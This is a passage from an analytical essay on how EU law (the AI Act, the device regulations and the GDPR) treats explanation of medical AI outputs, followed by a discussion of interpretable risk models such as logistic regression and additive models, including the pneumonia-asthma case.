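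Article 111 of the original Act exempted high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, had to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission's Omnibus proposal tied the 2026 cut-off to the new start dates. Under that proposal, a hospital could buy a sepsis alert in July 2028 and use it for years without the documentation that the Act requires for one sold a month later.

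A system loses the exemption if it changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining a network on newer notes or refitting a score to new patients could qualify, although the developer of a short score would find it easier to show exactly what had changed.

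### Why machinery left and medical devices stayed

For products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR and IVDR, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, in addition to the sector's own rules. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. Moving a law from Section A to Section B therefore keeps its products classified as high-risk but postpones the duties until they are written into the sector's rules.

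During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move all the Section A laws to Section B. Medical Device Network reports that it backed the move for medical devices by a large majority on 26 March 2026. EU governments refused, and a Council of the EU (2026) paper from April records "no support" among them for such a radical change to the structure of the Act, which would also have affected toys and lifts. The final compromise took only machinery out of Section A. According to Parliament's summary, AI in machinery will need to comply only with the sector's safety rules, which must ensure an equivalent level of protection.

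Part of the reason may be that the sector laws differ. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation already requires independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning. The MDR and IVDR have requirements for software but none written specifically for AI, so removing the Act's requirements would have left a larger gap. Governments could also address devices through the reform of the MDR and IVDR that the Commission had proposed in December 2025.

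MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, lobbied hard throughout, but unsuccessfully, for putting any AI requirements into the device regulations so that companies would not face overlapping obligations. The German chambers of commerce, in DIHK (2026), also complain that the Act makes the rules for medical software more complex and duplicates some of them. There is some truth in this, since the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where the device regulations already impose equivalent ones. Manufacturers can avoid doubling the work by adding the Act's requirements to the quality system and technical file they already keep for the MDR, as Taylor Wessing advises.

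The most persistent critic of an exemption is the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations. In its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned of a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act under cover of the wider reform. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from assessing devices, so it has an interest of its own, as MedTech Europe does. Its concern about a regulatory gap is still reasonable, because a move to Section B takes effect at once and the replacement rules may come much later.

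### The reform of the device regulations

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December, would amend the MDR and IVDR to reduce the burden on manufacturers. It would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, making the change that the Omnibus did not. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the MDR and IVDR would leave Section A, and the Act would apply to devices only to a very limited extent. The Commission would instead gain powers to set AI requirements under the device regulations. The German electrical industry association ZVEI, writing in E-HEALTH-COM (2026), supports the plan without reservation because companies would then follow one procedure. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the plan a "disruptive shift".

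Governments have been more open to this than they were in the Omnibus talks. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, notes that several delegations supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices, and that some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. The two Council papers do not necessarily conflict, because governments had rejected transferring every sector at once, while this proposal covers only devices and includes a way to replace the lost duties.

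Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the MDR and IVDR revisions on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that this version largely keeps the Commission's text. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act. EU governments agreed their own position on 8 December. According to the Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026), it includes plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI, an end to routine recertification every five years for most products, and a tailored exemption for hospitals that make devices in-house for unmet clinical needs.

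Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only once Parliament as a whole has adopted its position, which was expected in early 2027 according to the Council's June report. The reform is therefore not law, and medical devices remain in Section A. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 has to prepare for the Act's full requirements even though they may never apply directly to its product. If the reform passes in time, the legal case for a readable model will depend mainly on the device regulations and on AI rules that the Commission has yet to write. Emergency triage tools could be an exception, because their listing in Annex III does not depend on device law.

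## What EU law requires to be explained, and to whom

The developers' first premise is that the law requires a clinician to be able to interpret an AI system's output. For high-risk systems in the EU, this is almost the wording of the AI Act, but the Act doesn't define "interpret". In a weak sense, a doctor can interpret the 24% on her screen if she knows that it is the chance of dying in hospital, not within a year, and that about 24 of every 100 past patients with this score died. In a strong sense, she must also know why the 81-year-old woman got 24% and not 10%. A fine-tuned model with good documentation can satisfy the weak sense, but the legal case for the feature pipeline depends on something closer to the strong one.

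The explanation required also depends on who wants it. Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, sorted transparency duties in health care by whether they serve the developers themselves, the professionals who use a system, or patients. They also examined ten EU laws with transparency rules, in fields from financial markets to working conditions, and found that none defined transparency. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but their scheme fits the final Act fairly well. Regulators receive the most information, hospitals a selection of it, and most patients very little.

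### What regulators see

Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before selling them, so that authorities and notified bodies can judge whether the systems comply. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the developers optimised the system for, the origin of the training data, and signed and dated test reports.

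A developer could write nearly all of the technical documentation required by Annex IV for the network that reads admission notes. It would record which pretrained model the company started from, how many notes it used for further training, which hospitals they came from and how the network performed on notes from elsewhere. The provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which is harder. A developer can list and justify every weight in a ten-line score, but nobody can do this for billions of parameters. However, Annex IV requires the listed information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a description of the network's architecture and training would probably be enough.

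Two other items make providers consider explanation even if they decide against it. The provider must assess which technical measures hospital staff need to interpret the outputs. It must also record any trade-offs made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that chose a neural network over a readable score because the network was more accurate should therefore expect to justify that choice in writing. Doctors and patients will not see the justification, because authorities and notified bodies must keep the documentation confidential.

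### What hospitals and clinicians must be able to understand

The hospital gets instructions for use, which contain a selection from this file. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the main rule, which the 2026 amendments did not change. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article's next sentence links the type and degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers under the same chapter of the Act.

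The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists most of those duties for a hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions, check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems to present a risk, the hospital must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital can do most of this without knowing why a particular patient got a particular score, but oversight is the duty most likely to require that knowledge.

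Article 13 then lists what the instructions must contain. Most of it is information about the system as a whole: its purpose, its accuracy in testing and what might reduce it, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Two items, both introduced by "where applicable", come closer to what a doctor might ask at the bedside: the system's technical capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", and information that enables deployers to interpret the output.

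The drafters wrote "explain" in one item and "interpret" in the other, which suggests that they didn't regard the two as the same. They also made interpretation compulsory for every high-risk system in the article's opening sentence, but mentioned explanation only with the condition "where applicable". If nobody could interpret an output without an explanation of it, that condition would make little sense. Even if "where applicable" means "where an explanation matters for the use", rather than "where the developer has built one", the item only requires the provider to describe the system's capabilities, not to add a new one.

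Another item, which has no such condition, requires the instructions to describe the human oversight measures, including the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs. This may well mean that every high-risk system must have some such measure, but the measure could be modest. A scale from low to high risk, a confidence interval or a warning that the blood results are missing would help a doctor interpret a score without showing how the model calculated it.

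Doctors themselves hardly appear in Article 13, because the deployer is normally the hospital. The Act reaches them through human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
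- stay aware of automation bias;
- correctly interpret its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation;
- stop it.

Interpretation tools appear here only as an example, and only if they are available. The provider must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", or else identify measures the hospital can take. The list does not include reasons for an individual output. Still, the power to override is of little use to a doctor who has no grounds for overriding. For a case like that of the woman of 81, a network's provider could give general grounds by warning in the instructions that the model may overestimate risk in patients with long-standing dementia. That warning would probably count as an oversight measure. It would be less useful than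 a row in a table, because the doctor would have to remember it from a document she may have read a year ago.

It is also unclear who must have these abilities. Article 26 lets hospitals organise their own staff, so a hospital could name a senior radiologist to oversee a program that thirty of her colleagues use. But the right to override an output "in any particular situation" makes more sense if it belongs to the doctor treating the patient, and a sensible hospital would give it to that doctor.

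The device regulations already provide for doctors more directly. Under the MDR, manufacturers must give users, whether health professionals or lay people, clear information about a device's purpose, operation and limits. They must also reduce risks as far as possible through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on information and warnings. This order of priority is a better argument for building explanations into a device than anything in the AI Act. If doctors tend to follow mistaken scores, and showing them the reasons would make them do so less often, then improving the screen is better than adding a warning to the instructions. The argument holds only if showing the reasons has that effect, which is a question for experiments on clinicians.

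### What patients can ask for under the AI Act

Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Separately, the provider of a system that interacts directly with people, such as a symptom chatbot, must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This second duty applies even to the lowest-risk devices, but it doesn't require the provider to explain how the system arrived at its advice.

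The right to an explanation is in Article 86. On the European Commission's *Article 86* page, several conditions stand between a patient and that right:

- The system must be high-risk because Annex III lists it, and systems for critical infrastructure don't count.
- The deployer must have taken a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree.
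- The person must consider that it harms his or her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition excludes most medical AI, which is high-risk only through Annex I. Patients assessed by a program that detects tumours therefore have no rights under Article 86. Annex III does cover emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare. A man who waits six hours with chest pain because software ranked him as non-urgent could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but probably not before December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin.

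Writers on the subject often miss that Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a program that marks a nodule on a lung scan and gives an 87% probability of cancer. The patient asks for the reason, and the radiologist, who has only a score and a heat map, cannot give one. Ankolekar writes that the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give affected people clear and meaningful explanations, but Article 86 does not apply to this program, because it is high-risk only as a device. Oddly, someone refused a loan because of a credit score can demand an explanation, because Annex III lists credit scoring, while someone who has part of a lung removed after an AI-assisted diagnosis cannot.

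Patients who qualify can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Schnurr, an information systems economist, concludes in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) that the right covers the system's role and not its output. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, interprets the right much more broadly in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), as obliging companies to disclose meaningful information about the logic and factors behind a decision.

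Schnurr's reading leaves out half of the sentence. The decision does belong to the hospital, and explaining that decision is different from explaining the software's calculation. For the man with chest pain, the main elements might be that his heart tracing was normal, that the software ranked him as low-risk and that the nurse agreed after examining him. He could dispute any of these without knowing how the model works. But if the nurse had simply followed the ranking, the ranking would be the main element, and an explanation that only reported it would give him nothing to dispute. *Recital 171*, from the Act's preamble, supports the generous reading in this situation, because it states that the explanation should give people a basis on which to exercise their rights. It also narrows the right, since it refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output, while Article 86 refers only to decisions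 taken on the basis of it.

A hospital may also find it hard to give the explanation. Article 13 requires transparency that allows deployers to meet their duties under one section of the Act, which does not include Article 86. A provider could therefore comply with Article 13 and still leave the hospital with little to tell the patient. A hospital that buys triage software would do well to require the missing information in the contract.

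Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that it may therefore have limited effect, because data protection law already contains an equivalent right. An Austrian manual on Article 86, the Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives credit scoring and health and life insurance as examples of decisions in which AI may be involved, so a patient may be in a stronger position to obtain an explanation from an insurer than from a radiologist.

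### What patients can ask for under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has no list like Annex III. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles patients to a copy of the personal data that a hospital holds about them, including any risk score in their records. The hospital must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences only if it uses automated decision-making of the kind that Article 22 restricts.

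Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which require either the person's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, there must be safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human review the case and to contest the result. A hospital that let software decide on its own who got an intensive-care bed would need to fit one of these exceptions.

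Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician formally takes the decision, and calls this a paradox. Human oversight protects patients, but it also removes their claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act seems to fill this gap because it covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of an AI system's output, but it applies only to the uses in Annex III. The paradox therefore remains for the patient with the lung nodule but is weaker for the man with chest pain.

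The Court of Justice of the EU has also narrowed the gap. In December 2023 it decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. An applicant who was refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had worked out the score. The agency argued that it only prepared decisions, which the banks then took. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score because it took no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

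The Court's second judgment, about Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, addressed what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few people could understand either. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that regarded some of the information as a trade secret would have to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

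This judgment suggests that a readable model is not enough by itself, since a table of regression weights is also a formula. But a hospital with such a table can easily produce the answer the Court had in mind. It could tell the woman's family that without the entry for confusion her risk would have been, say, 16% instead of 24%. A hospital with a network could make a similar statement by running the program again on an altered note. It could not safely offer a rationale written by another language model, like the one clinicians preferred in Hou and Wang's survey, because that rationale doesn't describe the procedure the network actually applied.

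The EU's data protection authorities have said in guidelines that a decision is "solely automated" unless someone with the authority and competence to change it has more than a token role in making it. A doctor who examines the woman with pneumonia, talks to her family and treats the 24% as one fact among several clearly decides for herself. So do reviewers like those in the Texas insurance pilot, who often overruled the software. A triage nurse who has forty people in the waiting room and departs from the software's ranking once a month is much closer to the bank clerk who follows a credit score.

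How often staff follow the software doesn't settle the question, though. A radiologist may agree with a very accurate program in 99 cases out of a hundred because she has looked at every scan and the program was right. Better evidence is what happens when the program is wrong, and whether she had the time and information to notice. Most hospitals also differ from the companies in the SCHUFA case. The Court was worried that the agency knew the method while the bank took the decision, whereas a hospital that runs the software itself is responsible for both. But the hospital may understand the software no better than the bank understood the score. Neither case involved a doctor, so it is uncertain how far a court would extend them to medicine.

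Put together, the two laws give patients very uneven rights:

| Decision | Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Information about the logic under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist diagnoses cancer after software flags a scan | No | Only if she relies so heavily on the software that it effectively decides |
| Emergency staff make a patient wait because software ranked him as low-risk | Yes | Possibly, if they hardly ever depart from the ranking |
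| A public authority uses software to refuse someone a healthcare service | Yes | Yes, if nobody reviews the refusal in earnest |
| A doctor plans care using a risk model that the hospital built for itself | No, unless Annex III lists the use | Unlikely |

The AI Act therefore does not give every patient a right to an explanation. Patients may still have rights under national law, which governs informed consent to treatment in most situations. A doctor who recommends an operation must explain why, whether or not software contributed to the recommendation. She can meet this duty without knowing how the software works, as long as she has reasons of her own.

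### Whether the Act requires a method of explanation

The provider may have to give hospitals some means of explaining individual outputs, either by using an interpretable model or by adding a post-hoc method. Legal writers and officials disagree about whether the law requires this.

Schnurr, who holds a chair at the University of Regensburg, argues that the provider generally need not do so. His paper was published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include both regulators and companies. He distinguishes broad interpretability, which means understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, which means understanding why it produced a particular output. He thinks good documentation of a system's characteristics, limits and risks can usually provide enough of both. Much of this documentation could follow the format of model cards, short standard descriptions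 that developers already publish with their models.

Schnurr would require interpretable models or post-hoc methods only where guidelines or standards for a particular field identified a need. In his view, the people writing those documents should first ask whether such methods are feasible in that field, how much accuracy would be lost and whether the methods reduce the risk. He also suggests that telling users how uncertain an output is may sometimes work better than explaining it, which is close to what the clinicians in Toronto requested. His conclusion suits companies that sell large opaque models, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

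In support, Schnurr cites Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, who reached a similar view in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023). They found no obligation to use explainable AI methods and considered documentation, transparency and human oversight the Act's main instruments. But they analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no Article 86. Its list of what instructions for use must contain also lacked the two "where applicable" items on explaining and interpreting outputs, so their conclusion needs checking against the final wording.

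The additions to the final text mention explanation, but as something to describe where it exists or is relevant, so the reading that Article 13 does not require it mostly survives. The negotiating history supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a much stronger Article 13, which would have required providers to use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, and users to know enough to explain decisions to the people affected. The final Act contains neither requirement. Courts don't always give much weight to abandoned amendments, but it is hard to argue that the Act implies a duty that Parliament proposed and the final text left out.

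European officials have described the duty in stronger terms. In June 2025, the European Commission's health department announced *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and the device regulations fit together. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of national representatives, had endorsed it. *MDCG 2025-6* describes explainability as a binding obligation for high-risk medical AI. Under this guidance, manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI in a device, and must provide safeguards, interpretation tools and user interfaces that make its outputs meaningful. The guidance adds that transparency is not optional and that the conformity assessment will cover it.

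This seems to contradict Schnurr directly, but a notice at the front of the guidance states that the views in it are not legally binding, that it is not a Commission document, and that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. The guidance also doesn't explain how the wording of Articles 13 and 14 leads to a general duty to provide interpretation tools. Article 14 gives these tools as an example of what to take into account if they are available. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology, because the officials use "explainability" for things that Schnurr would call documentation. In one answer, they attribute explainability to clear instructions and information about the system's capabilities and limits.

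The preamble partly supports each side. Recital 72, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, opens with concerns about the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems and states that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. This supports the officials, as does Recital 27, which makes explainability part of transparency. However, the remedies in Recital 72 are instructions for use, information about risks, examples of good and bad uses, and oversight measures that help with interpretation. It doesn't mention interpretable models, and it calls for deployers to understand the system, including its strengths and limitations, rather than the reasons for each output. It also requires information that suits "the needs and foreseeable knowledge" of the system's users, which would rule out some of the more technical post-hoc displays. In any case, a recital helps to interpret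 the articles of an EU law but cannot add duties to them.

Schnurr has the better case on the wording. The Act requires that hospitals be able to interpret outputs but doesn't prescribe how, so *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability* goes too far in reading it as a mandate for explanations. Schnurr is less convincing when he suggests that general documentation can help people infer why a system gave a particular output, since even full documentation of a network wouldn't explain the woman's 24%. His argument works better if "interpret" in Article 13 has only its weak sense, because documentation then wouldn't have to help people infer the reasons for a particular output.

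The officials' view may still matter more in practice. The national representatives in these two groups come from the governments that designate and supervise notified bodies, and the guidance is addressed to notified bodies as well as manufacturers. A company that submits an opaque sepsis alert with no interpretation tool should expect the notified body to ask why, and it will need a good answer in the part of its documentation that assesses what hospital staff need. It could answer that doctors in its tests used the alert safely without such a tool. That would be a respectable argument under the Act, though a cautious manufacturer might find it easier to add a tool.

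Even if the officials are right, the law does not require an interpretable model. An interpretation tool can be a post-hoc method attached to a neural network, such as highlighted words in a note. The developers' first premise is therefore true, but it doesn't by itself favour the feature pipeline, because both kinds of system can give the doctor something to interpret. The wording does favour the pipeline where it requires correctness. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output "correctly", and Article 13 requires that the instructions be correct as well as clear. If a provider adds highlighting to its network and describes it as showing why the model gave its output, that description may be false. If the highlighted words did not drive the prediction, the tool makes a correct interpretation less likely, and the provider could be in a worse legal position than if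 it had shown only the number.

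## How a transparent feature pipeline works, and where it becomes opaque

The AI Act's requirement for correct interpretation favours the feature pipeline only if the pipeline shows how it produces its output, which is the developers' second premise. This premise holds best for the last step, where the arithmetic is short enough to do on paper. The earlier steps are harder to follow because software has to turn an untidy record into variables and somebody has to choose which ones to use.

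### From the record to a percentage

Suppose a 78-year-old man comes to hospital with pneumonia, and his record consists of a nurse's measurements, blood results, a referral letter and a doctor's typed note. The pipeline's developers have already selected the features it uses. They might have started with several hundred and kept ten, partly on doctors' advice and partly with a statistical procedure that drops features that add little accuracy. The pipeline extracts these features from his record. It can calculate his age from his date of birth and copy his breathing rate from a database field, but to find out whether he has heart failure it may have to search the note for phrases or pass it to a language model. A simple model then combines the values, and the screen shows his risk and how much each feature contributed to it.

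Logistic regression, the usual choice of simple model, adds up contributions on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can add any number of contributions and still end up with a valid risk. In symbols:

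log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the risk, each x is the value of a feature, each β is the weight that training gave it, and β₀ is the baseline for a patient with none of the risk factors. If the sum is s, the risk is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). With invented weights, the man's table might look like this:

| Row | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 | 2% |
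| Aged 75 or over | +1.4 | −2.6 | 7% |
| Fast breathing | +1.1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Low albumin (a blood protein) | +0.9 | −0.6 | 35% |

Each row contains a claim about the patient that his doctor can check. Perhaps the nurse counted his breaths just after he had walked in from the car park, and he is now breathing normally. The doctor can strike out that row, bringing the total to −1.7 and the risk to about 15%, which might be low enough to treat him at home. She can also dispute the model, perhaps by asking why a man of 74 gets nothing for his age, or by pointing out that no row covers the drugs he takes to suppress his immune system. She can't judge by reading whether 1.1 is the right weight for fast breathing, because that depends on the patients whose records the developers used.

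Fast breathing adds 1.1 to any patient's log-odds of dying, which triples the odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on the patient's other features. It adds about 20 points for this man and only about 3 for a young patient with normal albumin. A doctor who remembered "fast breathing adds 20 points" would badly overestimate the danger to the young patient.

Some clinical scores simplify the sum further so that nobody needs a computer. Their developers divide each weight by a common unit and round the result to a whole number. With a unit of 0.5, the man's weights become 3, 2 and 2 points, and a printed table would convert his 7 points to a risk of 38%. Rounding changes his estimated risk by about three percentage points, but any member of staff can work it out in a few seconds. CURB-65, a real score for pneumonia, is simpler still and gives one point each for confusion, raised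 urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over.

Other developers go the other way and allow more detail than a single weight per feature. If logistic regression treats age as a number, every extra year adds the same amount of risk, and real risks rarely behave like that. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve that it learns from the data, and it can add terms for pairs of features:

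log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The doctor finds the patient's age on the age curve, reads off the contribution and adds it to the others. A pairwise term such as f₁₂ is a grid instead of a curve. Explainable boosting machines, the best-known software for this kind of model, build each curve from many small decision trees.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. In their curve for age, the risk of dying is flat until about 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off at around 90. Their grid for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most for the youngest adults, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from those of later life. A model with one weight for age and one for cancer could not represent either pattern.

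### What the model learned about asthma

The pneumonia records came from a large research project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods they tried. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read, including one that assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

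The rule matched the data, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek medical help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low.

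The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without those patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually thorough care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody would find out until women were harmed. So they chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could see that weight and change it.

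When Caruana and colleagues returned to the records twenty years later, their additive model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs of features. It again rated asthma as protective. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had not noticed these two effects. The team describes correcting such a term by setting it to zero or by redrawing its graph, for example so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can remove one without shifting the predictions for patients as a whole.

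The graphs also showed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Somebody had apparently entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal. Patients without a blood urea measurement had a lower risk than average, which suggests that doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

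This is good evidence for the second premise and against the view that proven accuracy is enough. The asthma effect would have improved the model's accuracy on further patients from the same hospitals, since patients with asthma really did die less often there. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. An insurer could use the original version to predict deaths, but a hospital would have to repair it before using it to decide on treatment.

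Somebody had to notice that the asthma rule made no medical sense, and less surprising errors are easier to miss. In an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the 1990s neural network had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody suspected it, because the readable rules happened not to mention those conditions. Reading a simple model is therefore a poor way to audit a complex one trained on the same data. Repairing the model also takes judgement. Anyone who sets the asthma term to zero is assuming that asthma makes no difference to a patient whom the hospital sends home. That is very likely wrong as well, and nobody can estimate the right value from the records.

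### Too many rows

An additive model with 56 terms is already harder to take in than a table with four rows. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency that a model can lose. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation, and decomposable if every input, weight and step has a meaning that a person can grasp. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single best solution, but there is no similar guarantee for a large neural network.

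The table for the man of 78 has all three properties. But a short formula is simulatable because it is short, and Lipton argues that no type of model is simulatable by nature. A regression with thousands of weights or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. The 2026 study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

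Caruana and colleagues' second example was a larger model that predicted which patients would return to hospital within thirty days of discharge. It was trained on almost 200,000 records with 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms. The model is still decomposable, since anyone can look up a single term, but nobody could simulate it. For individual patients, the researchers instead sorted the terms by contribution and displayed the six largest.

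One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning. The four largest contributions came from counts of hospital visits: 40 in all, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three. Large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug came next. This list is informative, but its six contributions add up to about 1.5 on the log-odds scale, while the patient's total is nearly 5 above the average. A doctor who reads all six therefore sees less than a third of what raised the prediction, and any mistake in the record could easily be in a feature that isn't listed.

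Caruana and colleagues accept that six terms cannot give a complete explanation. They say that often fewer than a hundred terms are relevant to any one patient. A researcher with enough time could read them all, but a doctor on a ward round won't. The display shows her an accurate extract from the calculation, but, as with highlighted words in an admission note, she can't tell how much the missing part matters. A hospital's safety committee, however, could reasonably go through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model before anyone used it.

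### Weights that depend on the other features

Those four counts of visits overlap, because any stay in the past three months also counts toward the past six months, the past year and the total. The model has spread one fact, that this patient keeps coming back, over four rows. When features rise and fall together, the data do little to determine how the weight is divided among them. Retraining on slightly different records might give one count most of the weight and even make another's weight negative, which would change the explanation but hardly change the predictions.

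Leaving out a related feature can reverse the sign of a weight. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Doctors vaccinate vulnerable people first, so without those features the vaccine's weight reflects their higher risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests using this effect deliberately to repair the pneumonia model. If developers added a suitable feature that was closely correlated with asthma and then retrained the model, the weight for asthma would probably turn positive without anyone editing it by hand.

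*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) examines children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. An ordinary regression made sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, look protective. The researchers then fitted a sparse model, which keeps only a few terms but allows pairs of exposures to interact. In this model, sulphur dioxide seemed to do more harm in combination with nitrogen dioxide or high temperatures, its estimated relative risk rose by 10%, and it no longer looked protective. Both models were readable, but a doctor shown only the ordinary regression would have seen a misleading table.

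Feature selection is another choice that the finished table does not show. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method that finds several alternative sets of concepts to explain the same data, so that an expert can pick the set closest to medical expectations. On health records, it found four of the five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance. The method makes the choice visible, but an expert who always prefers the familiar explanation might reject the one that would have exposed something like the asthma effect.

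The easiest mistake is to read a weight as a cause. In the man's table, his risk without fast breathing is 15%. If the nurse miscounted his breaths, that is the right number to use. If he really is breathing fast and a doctor slows his breathing with a sedative, the score will also fall to 15%, but he will be in more danger than before. The row shows how the model uses his breathing rate, not how changing that rate would affect him.

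Kang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that regression coefficients teach clinicians about the underlying disease. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) criticises this reading, citing among other examples a study of 7,368 children. The study reported that other allergic conditions were "independent risk factors" for asthma because each was still associated with it after adjustment for the rest. The paper says it is unclear what this means. The adjusted figure for one condition depends on which others are included, and the researchers had let an automatic procedure choose them. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their own curves would change if they added or removed features and retrained. Coefficients can suggest causes worth investigating, and they explain the model's output, which is all that the second premise requires.

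### Features that software has to infer

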